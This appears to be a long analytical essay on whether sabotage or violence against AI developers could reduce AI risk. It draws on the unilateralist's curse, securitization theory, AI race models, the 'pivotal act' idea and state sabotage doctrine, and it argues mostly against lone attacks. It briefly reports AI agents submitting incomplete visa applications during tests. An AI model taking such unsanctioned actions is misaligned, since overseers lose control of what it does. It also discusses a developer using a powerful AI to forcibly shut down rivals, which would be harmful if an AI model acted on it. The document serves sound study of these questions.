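Suppose the act's true value is −1 and people's errors in estimating it follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5. A person has to overestimate the value by more than two standard deviations to think the act worthwhile, which happens 2.3% of the time. The last column of the table gives the estimate each person would have to reach before acting to keep the group's chance of a mistake at 5%.

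| People able to act | Chance that at least one acts wrongly | Estimate each should require |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3% | Above 0 is strict enough |
| 10 | 21% | About +0.28 |
| 100 | 90% | About +0.64 |
| 1,000 | Practically certain | About +0.94 |
| 10,000 | Practically certain | About +1.21 |

With 100 people who are each right almost 98% of the time, the harmful act is very likely to happen. If people are less reliable, it takes far fewer of them. Bostrom and colleagues use a standard deviation of 1 for the errors in people's estimates. With that and the same true value, the chance that at least one of four people acts by mistake is about 50%.

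It hardly matters if a few people are too cautious to do something good, because somebody else will probably do it, but a bad act is avoided only if everyone who could do it recognizes that they shouldn't.

The same thing happens at auctions, where economists call it the winner's curse. Bidders each estimate what an item is worth, and the highest bidder wins. Even if the average estimate is accurate, the highest one is probably too high, so the winner tends to overpay, and to overpay by more when there are more bidders. In the example above, the average of 100 estimates would be close to −1, but the highest would typically be about +0.25, and the person who made that estimate is the one who acts. He needn't be foolish or dishonest, since in a large enough group somebody will make an error that big by chance.

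### Three ways to lift the curse

In the 2016 paper, Bostrom and colleagues propose a *principle of conformity* as the remedy. Under this principle, someone acting for the common good in such a situation should become less willing to act alone, enough that the group would no longer act too often if everyone did the same. They describe three ways to follow it.

Talking is the obvious remedy for the unilateralist's curse, because people who pool their evidence and reasoning may come to agree. But they may not know who else could act, talking can leak dangerous information, and well-informed people often still disagree.

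Failing that, a person can correct his own estimate, as a careful bidder does by bidding less than he thinks the item is worth. He assumes he is the most optimistic person in the group and asks what the act would then be worth, since only in that case does his decision change anything. Under one set of assumptions in the paper, a lone decision-maker should act on any estimate above zero, but two people should each require 0.54 and four should each require 1. These thresholds depend on the assumptions behind them. In the worked example, if the true value were −0.5 instead of −1, there would still be about a 68% chance that at least one of 100 people would wrongly act, even if they all required +0.64.

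*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a LessWrong post, works through this kind of correction with a simpler model in which each person gets a private hint that the act is good or bad. Suppose the hints are right 75% of the time and the act is initially as likely to be good as bad. Someone with a favourable hint notices that his choice matters only if nobody else acts. If the others would all have acted on a favourable hint, their inaction means they all got unfavourable ones. With two other people, the chance that the act is good falls to 25%. With 14 others, it is less than one in a million.

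But the others can reason in the same way. If they all hold back regardless of their hints, he learns nothing from their inaction and has only his own judgement, which favours acting. They can escape this loop if each person with a favourable hint acts only some of the time, about 15% of the time in a group of 15. That is better than acting on every favourable hint, but the post's formulas still give about a 43% chance that somebody does the act when it is harmful. A majority vote among the same 15 people would be wrong less than 2% of the time.

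*Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2012) proves that when people who can't communicate all follow the best strategy they could share, none of them can improve the expected result by switching alone. The proof assumes that they have the same preferences and the same chance of seeing any given piece of evidence.

The remaining way is to leave the decision to someone else while keeping one's own opinion. The paper's slogan for this is "comply in action, defy in thought". Almost any fixed rule would help, even letting the tallest person decide, because the act would then depend on one typical estimate rather than the highest of many. More realistic rules are to obey laws and customs that discourage acting alone, to hold a vote, or to act only if a vote would probably go in favour. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they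 agreed to stop recombinant DNA research until they could discuss its safety. They met at Asilomar the following February and agreed on guidelines.

### The saboteur as the most optimistic estimator

Suppose a few thousand people fear that AI will kill everyone, and any of them could attack a developer. Each has an opinion about whether an attack would make extinction less likely, and most think it would make things worse or do nothing. If their errors vary at all, someone will think an attack would help, and that person is the one who attacks. The attacker's confidence is poor evidence that he is right, because in a group that size someone would be about as confident even if attacks were plainly harmful.

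Three features of sabotage make the curse worse. First, nobody can undo a death or make the public forget an attack. The curse also affects reversible acts, as Bostrom and colleagues point out, but the main harm there is the effort wasted on undoing them. Second, if violence damages the movement's standing, it harms everyone with the same aim, including those who would have voted against the attack. Third, nearly everyone who shares the saboteur's fear has already declined to do what he is planning, so he can see that he is the most optimistic member of the group.

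A lone saboteur would have trouble following any of the paper's remedies. Someone planning a crime can't discuss it openly with the people best placed to find the flaw in his reasoning. If he does raise it, others are likely to say no. A commenter on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, repeating hearsay, said that the man accused of attacking Altman's home had been openly interested in violence and that Stop AI and PauseAI had both rejected this. The law forbids the act, and an imagined vote among people who fear AI would go heavily against it.

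A lone saboteur might reasonably answer that the companies are the real unilateralists. If several laboratories can each build a superintelligence, the one that most underestimates the danger is the most likely to go ahead, even if all of them mean well. But this doesn't help his case, because the curse also applies to people who can each block something alone. The most pessimistic person then decides, and the group blocks too much. Bostrom and colleagues mention the possibility of a "costly tug-o-war between disagreeing agents", which fairly describes reckless developers and saboteurs each acting on their own estimates.

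Nobody knows how many potential saboteurs there are, but in the worked example the number matters little. Going from 100 people to 10,000 raises the threshold only from +0.64 to +1.21. Even without knowing the number, a would-be attacker can know that "it seems worth it to me" is too weak a standard.

### Where the fit is poor

#### Shared errors

In the model, each person's error is independent, but people who worry about AI read the same blogs and learn from the same few writers. If everyone made exactly the same error, the curse would disappear, and the chance that someone in a group of 100 acts wrongly would be 2.3%, the same as for one person. But shared sources also mean that the saboteur learns less from the others' restraint. Suppose 14 people have all taken their view of violence from one respected writer. In the model with hints, they count as a single unfavourable hint, which cancels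 the saboteur's favourable one and leaves him at even odds rather than less than one in a million.

A commenter on a LessWrong post about the curse made a related point by imagining a guru followed by 90% of the population. On a naive reading, any act the guru approves of would have majority support, even if the other 10% had independently concluded that he was wrong. The commenter's advice was "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally", meaning that people should form their own opinions but combine many before doing anything important. Opponents of violence seem to be doing more than repeating one opinion, since the futility, backfire and moral replies rest on different grounds, though their opinions are not fully independent.

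#### Abstaining for other reasons

People may also refrain from violence because they fear prison or find violence repulsive, whatever they think it would achieve. Zvi quotes a critic who says of people who fear AI and won't use violence that "they are cowards". If cowardice or conscience explained all of this restraint, the restraint would not be evidence about what violence achieves.

Suppose the hints are still right 75% of the time, but nine people in ten would never attack anyone. By a rough calculation, a person with a favourable hint who sees 14 others abstain should still think it 59% likely that an attack would do good. If he sees 100 others abstain, the figure drops to about 1.5%. Abstentions by a large number of people can therefore be strong evidence against an attack even if only a few of them are deciding on the merits, provided their judgements are independent.

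Opponents of violence have also published their reasons, which a would-be attacker can check for himself. Their statements are imperfect evidence of what people privately believe, because anyone who thought violence would work would have good reason to keep quiet. But a reason can be sound even if the person giving it is under pressure, so the published arguments are probably more useful to him than the number of people who have refrained from violence.

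#### Different aims

The model also assumes that everyone wants the same thing. A reader of *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* argued that any violence would probably come from a separate faction that wanted to distinguish itself from mainstream AI safety, as radical environmentalists have done. Members of such a faction might care less about political stability, or more about punishing the people they blame. In that case, other people's refusal to use violence wouldn't show that the faction had made a mistake by its own standards.

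This weakens the argument as advice to the attacker, but it gives everyone else no reason to want him to go ahead. The 2013 paper notes that when people act from self-interest, the public can suffer either because their interests differ from the common good or because they overestimate what they will gain. An attacker who wants fame or revenge poses both problems. The curse is therefore most useful as an argument to someone who sincerely wants what other worried people want. The challenge at the start of this report concerns the same kind of person.

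### Have lone dissenters done more good than harm?

The most awkward objection to the principle comes from Bostrom and colleagues, who proposed it. They concede that it is "not at all clear" that following it in the past would have made the world better. Much of what people now regard as progress began with individuals whose contemporaries disapproved of them. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret record that showed how badly the Vietnam War was going, and most people with access to the documents would presumably have voted against the leak. In the 2013 version, Bostrom and colleagues also consider Galileo. The principle apparently implies that he ought to have obeyed the Church, an implication they call "embarrassing".

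The two papers offer several replies. People may remember the lone dissenters who were right and forget those who did damage. The vote could also include people who weren't able to act, many of whom might have supported Ellsberg. Or there may have been too much conformity in the past for other reasons, and the curse happened to push it back towards the right level. In that case, removing the curse alone could make matters worse, which the 2013 paper compares to putting a new boot on one foot and leaving an old moccasin on the other.

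The 2013 paper also suggests that humanity may have been lucky. Centuries of good results may have required less luck than they seem to, because the results may not be independent. If people kept betting on science and innovation, history is closer to one large bet that turned out well. On this explanation, the past gives no reason to expect the next lone dissenter to be right.

Hornbein goes further in *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, another LessWrong post. He adds Stanislav Petrov, Oskar Schindler, Ignaz Semmelweis and Harriet Tubman to the list of people who did great good by acting alone. He also argues that strong pressures still discourage this. People copy those around them, stay loyal to their friends, and risk prison, lawsuits or a stalled career if they dissent. In his view, a general principle of conformity would add another obstacle, so anyone who wants to stop a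 particular act should point to the harm it would do. *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?* (2017), a blog post, similarly suggests that people may already, without knowing it, conform about as much as the curse requires.

Readers raised two main objections to Hornbein's argument. The first was that his examples often lack the shared aim that the curse assumes. The Church did not have Galileo's values, and many of the officials who kept the Pentagon Papers secret were implicated in what the papers revealed. The second was that technology now makes irreversible mistakes possible, so a habit that served people well in the past may no longer do so. Someone replied that people in every age could have said the same about their own time.

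In an exchange about violence, a reader tried to think of older technologies that let one person change history and came up only with weapons for assassinating important people. He said that in every case he could recall, he would rather the victim had lived. He was relying on memory, not a count, but Hornbein's own examples also include no assassinations. Petrov declined to report a false missile alarm as an attack, Semmelweis promoted handwashing, and Schindler and Tubman are famous for rescuing people. Good results from dissent and rescue don't establish that attacks also turn out well.

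Hornbein's argument about existing pressures is stronger. Prison, disgust and conscience already prevent almost all political violence, and they may deter more of it than the model requires. But they stop people who are afraid or kind, and the few who remain don't necessarily have the best judgement. Someone in that group can hardly exempt himself from the principle on the grounds that other people are already inhibited enough.

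### When institutions already do the work

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks society often handles the problem already. Many cities could probably afford to alter the climate by releasing sulphates, but it is hard to imagine one doing so against the wishes of the rest of the world, because countries now normally settle such matters by negotiation. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, since later tests exist to catch the dangers. Most new businesses fail, but a market economy benefits when people try. The chemist and the entrepreneur would be wrong to hold back merely because others were sceptical.

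The chemist's optimism is safe because somebody else checks the drug before patients take it, whereas nobody checks an attack before it hurts someone. A saboteur who appealed to Armstrong's argument would be relying on institutions to correct his mistakes while evading criminal law, the institution that deals with attacks by forbidding them in advance.

Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies, and gives future AI as an example of all three. This supports the complaint about developers and the case for rules that no single company can override, which most of the movement already wants.

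### Violence and other bold acts

The formula applies equally to nonviolent acts, such as publishing a dangerous discovery, leaking a company's secrets or founding an AI company in the belief that it will be the safe one. It would even have applied to Yudkowsky's TIME article proposing airstrikes, since many people with similar fears could have written something like it and all of them were affected by the reaction. If the curse were reason enough to condemn an attack, it would seem to be reason enough to condemn much whistleblowing too.

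The model also does not establish whether an attack is harmful. If *V*\* is positive, an attack would not be a mistake, and people who held back out of caution would be failing to do something useful. The model gives a reason to discount a favourable estimate, but the discount could be too small to change the answer. The case against violence therefore needs evidence about how attacks affect governments, companies and public opinion.

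Violence differs from other bold acts partly in what happens after a mistake. If an employee leaks a document that turns out to be trivial, other people can read it and decide to ignore it. An attack takes that choice away, at least from the victim. A commenter on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* argues that destructive acts also make a situation less predictable, while lasting solutions such as treaties have to be built. That seems generally right, though a leak can also have unpredictable effects.

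The victim's rights are another difference, and the formula handles them badly. It adds everything into one number, so an injury to an engineer is only a harm that a large enough benefit would outweigh. The moral objections in the previous section are about whether anyone may impose that injury on her in the first place. A vote wouldn't settle this either, because she would still have a right not to be attacked even if a majority approved. Widening the electorate helps to defend Ellsberg, but the public might not always vote against violence. Zvi says that polls no longer show clear opposition to political violence among large parts of the public, and that an Instagram comment section cheered the attack on Altman's home.

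Lawful force is less prone to the curse than lone sabotage, because it normally requires a decision by more than one person under rules that others can contest. But Bostrom and colleagues observe that where no international law exists, leaving decisions to national law only moves the problem from individuals to countries, and the country most in favour of acting decides. A government that bombed a foreign data centre on its own judgement would be in the same position as the lone saboteur, but could do much more harm. This favours a version of Yudkowsky's proposal in which many states agree on the rule and how to enforce it before anyone uses force.

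## Theories of racing and securitization

Opponents of violence often predict that attacks would speed up AI development by frightening governments and developers. Securitization theory, from political science, is relevant to how governments might react, and a 2013 mathematical model of racing is relevant to how developers might. Neither is about attacks on AI companies, and the model supports the prediction less than one might expect.

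### How an issue becomes a security issue

The theory of *securitization* comes from a group of scholars known as the Copenhagen School, and its main statement is a 1998 book by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde. According to the theory, an issue becomes a security issue through persuasion, whether or not the danger is real. A speaker with some authority presents the issue as a threat to the survival of something people value, such as their nation. If the audience accepts this, the speaker gains support for "emergency measures beyond rules that would otherwise bind" (the book's phrase, quoted in E-International Relations' *Racism and the Politics of Fear at the US-Mexico Border*). If the audience rejects it, the issue stays in ordinary politics.

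The theory's account of the audience is its weakest part. *‘Securitization’ revisited*, a review of the research, criticizes the 1998 book for never explaining how to tell when an audience has accepted a threat, or which audience counts. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Tony Blair failed to convince the British public but won the vote in Parliament, and that was enough to go to war. Some scholars use a change of policy as the test of acceptance, but policy can change a little or a lot. Others reject the sharp line between normal and emergency politics.

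For AI, it also matters how the threat is defined. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) distinguishes treating AI as a danger to one nation from macrosecuritization, which treats it as a danger to all of humanity. An attack on a developer could add a third framing, in which AI developers need protection.

| | AI endangers humanity | A rival's AI endangers the nation | Attackers endanger AI developers |
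|---|---|---|---|
| Likely speakers | Researchers and campaigners | Officials and companies | Officials and companies |
| What needs protecting | Everyone | The country and its lead in AI | Staff, buildings and secrets |
| Measures it could justify | A worldwide ban, inspections | Export controls, secret projects, a faster race | Surveillance, closed laboratories |

The movement can hardly object to securitization itself, because Yudkowsky treats AI as a threat to human survival that justifies extraordinary measures. He proposes a moratorium, with airstrikes as a last resort. His side wants governments to accept this first version of securitization, and the fear is that an attack would push them towards the other two.

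### From an attack to secrecy and a faster race

According to this theory, an attack would lead officials to see AI as a security problem, and security agencies would take over decisions that used to be public. Outsiders would no longer be able to see what developers are doing. The government would then protect the industry or take control of it, and talks with China would break down.

The first step is conjecture. An attack gives a speaker the named enemy and sense of urgency needed to present something as a threat. But officials could also treat it as an ordinary crime. A police investigation followed by a trial is close to the opposite of an emergency measure, since it applies existing rules.

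Research on how officials talk about AI provides little evidence about attacks on developers. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells examined 25 American texts and statements from government, technical organisations and the press, labelling passages by theme and counting how often themes occurred together. "Security" occurred with "risk" 145 times, with "adversary" 25 times and with "terrorism" only 7 times. They submitted the article in November 2024, before the recent attacks, so it can't show how officials would talk after one.

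Their study is more useful on the second step, from security to secrecy. They distinguish two ways of talking about danger. People who talk about *threats* name an enemy and justify exceptional measures, including secrecy, while people who talk about *risks* look for the causes of possible harm and justify precautions and safety margins. In the texts they studied, "regulation" occurred with "risk" 66 times but with "threat" only 7 times, while "militarization" occurred with "adversary" 18 times. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI mostly used the language of risk, even though it mentioned national security.

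So securitization can lead to regulation as well as secrecy. If an attack shifted the discussion from risks to enemies, it would encourage the language used to justify secrecy. That is a reasonable inference from the theory, but counting how often themes appear can't establish that the language causes the policy.

Secrecy makes public oversight harder, and it may also make the claims used to justify it harder to challenge. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) argues that people accept claims about a threat more easily when they have no direct experience to compare them with. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can.) Moving advanced work into classified programmes would leave few outsiders with that experience. But secrecy can arise without an attack. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) expects racing itself to promote secrecy and so weaken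 public debate about the risks. Anyone who blames an attack for secrecy would have to show how much the attack added to the secrecy that competition was already producing.

There is also some support for the next step, in which a security framing leads to faster development, again because of rivalry. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that policymakers who equate leadership in AI with national security create "a nearly irresistible argument against meaningful regulation". It cites Vice President Vance's warning in Paris in 2025 about hostile foreign powers using AI, and Amazon's claim, in a submission to the US government, that open markets and fast-moving technology served national security. These examples show that people make the argument, which has obvious appeal for companies that would rather not be regulated, but not that an attack would make it more persuasive.

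#### Cooperation between the United States and China

The boldest part of the prediction is that China would break off contact. Governments make treaties with each other, and a government that wanted one could negotiate without speaking to a campaign group.

Other reasons why agreement is difficult are better documented. In a *security dilemma*, one state takes a precaution, others can't tell whether it is defensive and respond with precautions of their own, and everyone ends up less safe (Critical Legal Thinking, *Key Concept*, 2025). Zeng (2025), in *ChatGPT as a security threat*, describes how ChatGPT's success made Chinese leaders anxious about falling behind the United States and about threats to the regime's ideology. China responded by regulating generative AI to protect domestic stability. The fear of a threat made rivalry worse but also produced restrictions on AI, which is evidence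 against the idea that securitization can only speed up AI development.

Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, look for another obstacle to coordination in official texts from 2023 to 2025. They measured which words tend to appear within fifteen words of each other. The word most closely associated with "safety" was "health" in EU texts and "robustness" in American texts. In Chinese texts, the word that covers both safety and security was most closely associated with "stability". Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments use the same vocabulary for different things, and that coordination fails because they have no common object to coordinate on. The differences look real, but word associations can't show that they cause negotiations to fail, and governments with different ideas of safety might still agree on a limit that suits them all.

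The events of 2026 are a weak test of the prediction. According to Axios, the United States and China agreed in September to hold a dialogue on AI, five months after the firebombing of Altman's home. The attack didn't make contact between them impossible, but a single attack, apparently by one man, is little evidence of what a sustained campaign would do.

### AI was already a security issue

By the autumn of 2026 the American government was treating AI as a security matter for its own reasons. Mahmood (2026) argued in May, in *America Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, that new AI models were "national security events" because they could find thousands of weaknesses in software that people thought was secure. According to Chatham House, a boom in military AI, the rise of "patriotic tech" and a push for national self-sufficiency could securitize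 the race further.

On 4 October President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate AI policy. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the head of the country's intelligence agencies will lead it. The defence secretary is a member. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the Force has 120 days to report on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties and the possible downsides of overregulation.

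Clayton explained the Force's purpose by pointing to what AI systems and their makers do. In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), he says developers are responsible when their products hack websites, and cites Anthropic's AI agents submitting 20 incomplete visa applications during tests. The Force is considering whether to require companies to report such incidents. He says this builds on the White House accord of late September, in which leading companies accepted voluntary safety principles.

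At the Force's first meeting, members set up committees on incident reporting, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race* reports that Clayton also talked about spying. He cited the case of an OpenAI employee whom prosecutors accuse of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, though he didn't say any state was behind it.

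These steps weaken the prediction in one respect, because if AI becomes a security issue anyway, an attack can't be the main cause and its extra effect may be small. A security official is also asking developers for more information. Trump said the Force would consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations, which does not suggest a retreat into secrecy. A voluntary accord and an advisory report are not emergency measures in the Copenhagen School's sense, so much of this looks like ordinary politics, though with a security official in charge.

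But a narrower form of the prediction could still be true. The Force's aim of holding developers responsible for harm conflicts with its aim of protecting them from spies and rivals. An attack would give officials another reason to concentrate on protection. A company that kept an auditor out because of a bomb threat would have a more sympathetic excuse than one that did so to save money. This is still conjecture, but it doesn't assume that a lone attacker could turn AI into a security issue.

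### A model of a reckless race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model the danger that developers will neglect safety in order to win. There are *n* teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random from anywhere between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is

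$$c - s$$

and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI is safe with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Only the winner's precautions matter, because the winner's AI changes everything.

The value of *µ* sets how much skill counts compared with recklessness. Dropping all precautions adds one point to a team's score. That is rarely enough to overtake a more skilled rival if *µ* is 10, but it outweighs any advantage in skill if *µ* is 0.5.

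Every team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival wins safely, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is *enmity*. At *e* = 0 the teams don't care who wins safely, and at *e* = 1 a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If all teams choose the same safety level *s*, each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*. Winning in place of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it, so cutting the corner gains it *εse*/*µ*. The cost is that it might have won anyway, and its AI is now *ε* more likely to cause a disaster, which costs it *ε*/*n* on average. The teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the cost, which gives

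$$s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

or full safety if this comes to more than 1. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs. Greater enmity and more teams make *s* smaller, and a higher *µ* makes it larger.

If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses a safety level of

$$s(x) = \frac{x}{en - e + 1}$$

again with a maximum of 1. Weak teams gamble because they have little chance of winning otherwise, and strong teams are more careful. If everyone knows everyone's capability, what matters is the leader's advantage *Δ* over the team in second place. The leader's safety level is *Δ*/*e*, up to 1. That is the most caution it can afford before the runner-up finds it worthwhile to take bigger risks and overtake it.

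The paper's formulas give the following chances of disaster. The numbers show how the model behaves and are not estimates for real companies.

| Teams | Enmity | *µ* | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

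Less enmity always makes the race safer. Having fewer teams usually does too, except when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, with *µ* at 4 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%, because a reckless weak team is less likely to win against more opponents.

Surprisingly, in every case the paper considers, the race is safest when teams know neither their own position nor their rivals', because a team that doesn't know it is behind has less reason to gamble. Whether it is safer for teams to know only their own position or everyone's depends on the model's other parameters. In the third row of the table, it is safer for them to know everyone's.

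### What an attack would change in the model

Enmity in the model is how much one team minds another team winning. Attackers aren't building an AI, so a developer's fear of them doesn't count as enmity, and the model doesn't predict that this fear would make the race more dangerous. Enmity would rise if companies blamed each other for an attack, or if a government suspected a foreign rival. It might also fall, since companies that face the same danger have a reason to help one another.

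A new version of the model could include attackers. A team that expects violence might want to finish sooner, which would reduce its safety, but it might also lose staff or spend months on security, which would slow it down. The result would depend on which effect was larger, and the 2013 model gives no way to compare them.

Secrecy causes a second problem for the prediction. If attacks made developers hide their progress from rivals, the risk of disaster in the model would often fall. In the first row of the table, it falls from 42% to 33% when teams can no longer see each other's capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues even suggest encouraging secrecy in some situations.

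This isn't very reassuring because, as they add in a footnote, secrecy can also make it harder to build trust and reach agreements. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models a case where this matters more. AI companies agree to slow down, but each has internal systems that its rival can't observe until it releases them. The longer the delay before release, the bigger the lead a company can build before its rival can respond, and the more tempting it is to break the agreement. So secrecy may calm a race between companies that aren't cooperating, but it may also wreck an attempt to cooperate.

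The 2013 model also includes only the teams, with no public, auditors or employees who might raise the alarm, so it can't show the harm done by hiding information from them. Someone can believe without contradiction that companies should know less about each other's progress and that regulators should know much more.

#### Fewer competitors

The effect of the number of teams is the hardest part of the model for opponents of violence to answer. If an attack put one team out of the race and changed nothing else, the risk in the model would usually fall. With enmity at 1, *µ* at 2 and each team knowing only its own capability, going from five teams to four cuts the risk from 67% to 60%.

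This depends heavily on there being few teams and on nobody replacing the one that drops out. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2020 study that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries. If all 72 were serious competitors on equal terms, removing one would lower the risk by less than a twentieth of a percentage point. Only a few developers are near the frontier, so 72 is too many, but the effect of removing one of those few would depend on how quickly others could take over its work. Armstrong and colleagues would reduce the number of teams by encouraging them to merge, which has the same effect in the formula and hurts nobody.

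State control could work in a similar way. If two national projects with enmity of 1 replaced five companies with enmity of 0.5, and the other assumptions stayed the same, the risk would fall from 44% to 33%, even though the teams would be twice as hostile. Governments can also be slow, and a project that needs official approval at every stage might take longer than one run by an ambitious founder. So an attack that led to a government takeover wouldn't necessarily make AI arrive sooner or be more dangerous.

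But the model may understate the danger from national projects. It only covers enmity up to 1, and Armstrong and colleagues mention but do not analyse the possibility that teams might hate each other enough to prefer a disaster to a rival's victory. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think states could come close to this. They compare it to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if the alternative was falling behind.

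### When a developer plans to stop the others

Enmity applies much better when the person threatening force runs a competing project. Some people worried about AI have proposed that the first company to build a safe and very powerful AI should use it to shut down every other project. They call this a *pivotal act*. The AI researcher Andrew Critch argued against it in 2022, and much of his argument is about the harm the plan would do before anyone carried it out.

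A company with this plan would have to hire people who are comfortable treating the rest of the world as opponents, and those people would find it hard to work with other organisations in good faith. As the company grew, Critch expects staff to become suspicious of each other too, because a colleague who voiced an outside opinion might seem disloyal. If the company got a powerful AI, its staff would feel pressure to use it quickly, before a competitor could stop them.

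Other companies would probably find out about the plan, since people change jobs and talk. They would learn that a rival was willing to damage their property, and they might fear for their own safety. Losing the race would then mean being shut down by force, so they would take more risks to avoid it. In the terms of the 2013 model, merely having the plan raises *e* for everyone.

Critch objects to AI developers being the ones who prepare to shut down an AI that has escaped control, but not to humanity having the means to do so. He thinks a worried company should show influential outsiders what its systems can do and let them help bring in regulation. In his view, supporters of pivotal acts wrongly assume that whoever builds the AI must also solve the political problem alone.

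His evidence is mostly his own experience. He had met at least a dozen people who seriously supported such plans, but he says the leading laboratories did not support them, so he had no example of a major developer suffering these effects. The mechanism is still believable, because people generally trust someone less after learning that he is prepared to use force against them.

Part of the argument carries over to campaigners. A safety researcher can't work closely with a company whose staff suspect that she would approve of sabotage if it were more likely to succeed. Critch also complains about people who joke about destroying AI hardware in a way that leaves listeners unsure whether they mean it. Those jokes could reduce trust somewhat even if nobody acts on them. The effect on the race is probably weaker than in his original case, though, because campaigners have no powerful AI to carry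 out a threat with, and suspicion of them gives one company no particular reason to try to overtake another.

### Sabotage between states

Some respected people have argued for threats of sabotage against AI projects, which might seem to help the case for violence. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a doctrine called *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM, in which no country tries to gain total dominance through AI because each knows its rivals would disable the project before it succeeded. They model the idea on mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers don't attack each other because doing so would bring their own ruin.

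Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states would have reason to act against a rival's AI project whether or not the rival kept control of its AI, because a rival that lost control would endanger everyone and one that kept it could dominate everyone else. They hope for a stalemate that delays superintelligence and gives countries time to agree on inspections. They don't think a voluntary pause would hold, because each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret.

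This challenges a simple version of the futility reply, because if threats of sabotage can delay a superpower's project, force isn't useless against AI in principle. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also allows that attacks, or the threat of them, can keep leading developers from rushing ahead, although it calls the considerations inconclusive. But MAIM requires a kind of threat that private people can't make.

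Deterrence works by offering the other side a way to avoid being attacked. A government can tell a rival which projects it would tolerate, accept inspections as proof, and then hold back. A lone attacker can promise only that he himself will stop, not that others with the same fears will, so a developer that gave in to him would gain very little safety. Nobody can negotiate with him without knowing who he is, and once his identity is known, the police can arrest him.

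States also have to worry about what happens to them after they act. Hendrycks and colleagues want each side to know in advance how the other would respond at every stage, so that a limited act doesn't grow into a war by mistake. They say the doctrine works only among "rational actors". A person who expects to die or go to prison has much less to lose than a government, so a stable standoff with him is hard to reach.

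The authors draw this distinction themselves. They propose to influence what rival states *intend* to do, but to deny dangerous capabilities to terrorists and other "rogue actors", because such people are less predictable. They are thinking mainly of people who would misuse AI and don't discuss someone who attacks a developer to stop its work, but their reason applies to that person too.

MAIM might not work even between governments. A country might hide its project, misjudge how far along a rival was, or strike early for fear of soon being too late. MAIM also does not meet Yudkowsky's description of lawful force, because a country could attack a rival's project even if no treaty forbade that project. The unilateralist's curse would therefore still apply among countries.

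Private sabotage could make such a standoff more dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the risk of escalation between great powers rises when it is hard to tell who carried out a cyberattack. If an American activist secretly damaged an American project while Washington was expecting sabotage from Beijing, officials might blame China and retaliate. This is speculation, but an attack meant to slow AI down could in this way start a conflict between the countries that would need to agree to a global ban.

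## Experiments on violent tactics and public support

Researchers can test how news of violence affects public opinion, though they can't test in advance how Washington or Beijing would react to attacks on AI developers. The results mostly count against violence. The main exception is that a violent group can make a peaceful group with the same cause more popular.

### How a violent group could help or harm a peaceful one

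The radical flank effect is the effect of a movement's extreme wing on support for its moderates, and it can be positive or negative. In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) attribute the negative effect to guilt by association, in which people hold the extremists' behaviour against everyone on the same side. They attribute the positive effect to contrast, since a group that organises petitions looks reasonable next to one that throws stones, and people find it easier to identify with.

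Violence might also help moderates without changing public opinion. Chenoweth and Schock (2015) list several ways this could happen, drawn from earlier research starting with Herbert Haines's work on how civil rights groups were funded. Moderates may seem less threatening to people in power, or a political crisis may end in their favour. Opinion experiments can't test these possibilities, so they can't show that a violent flank never helps.

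### Violent protest, peaceful protest and no protest

The broadest evidence is a meta-analysis by Orazani, Tabri and colleagues (2021), which pooled 16 results from 4,598 participants on how a movement's tactics affect support from outsiders. Nonviolent movements got more support than violent ones, with average support differing by a quarter of a standard deviation (*d* = 0.25). If you picked at random one person who had read about a nonviolent movement and one who had read about a violent movement, the first would be more supportive about 57% of the time.

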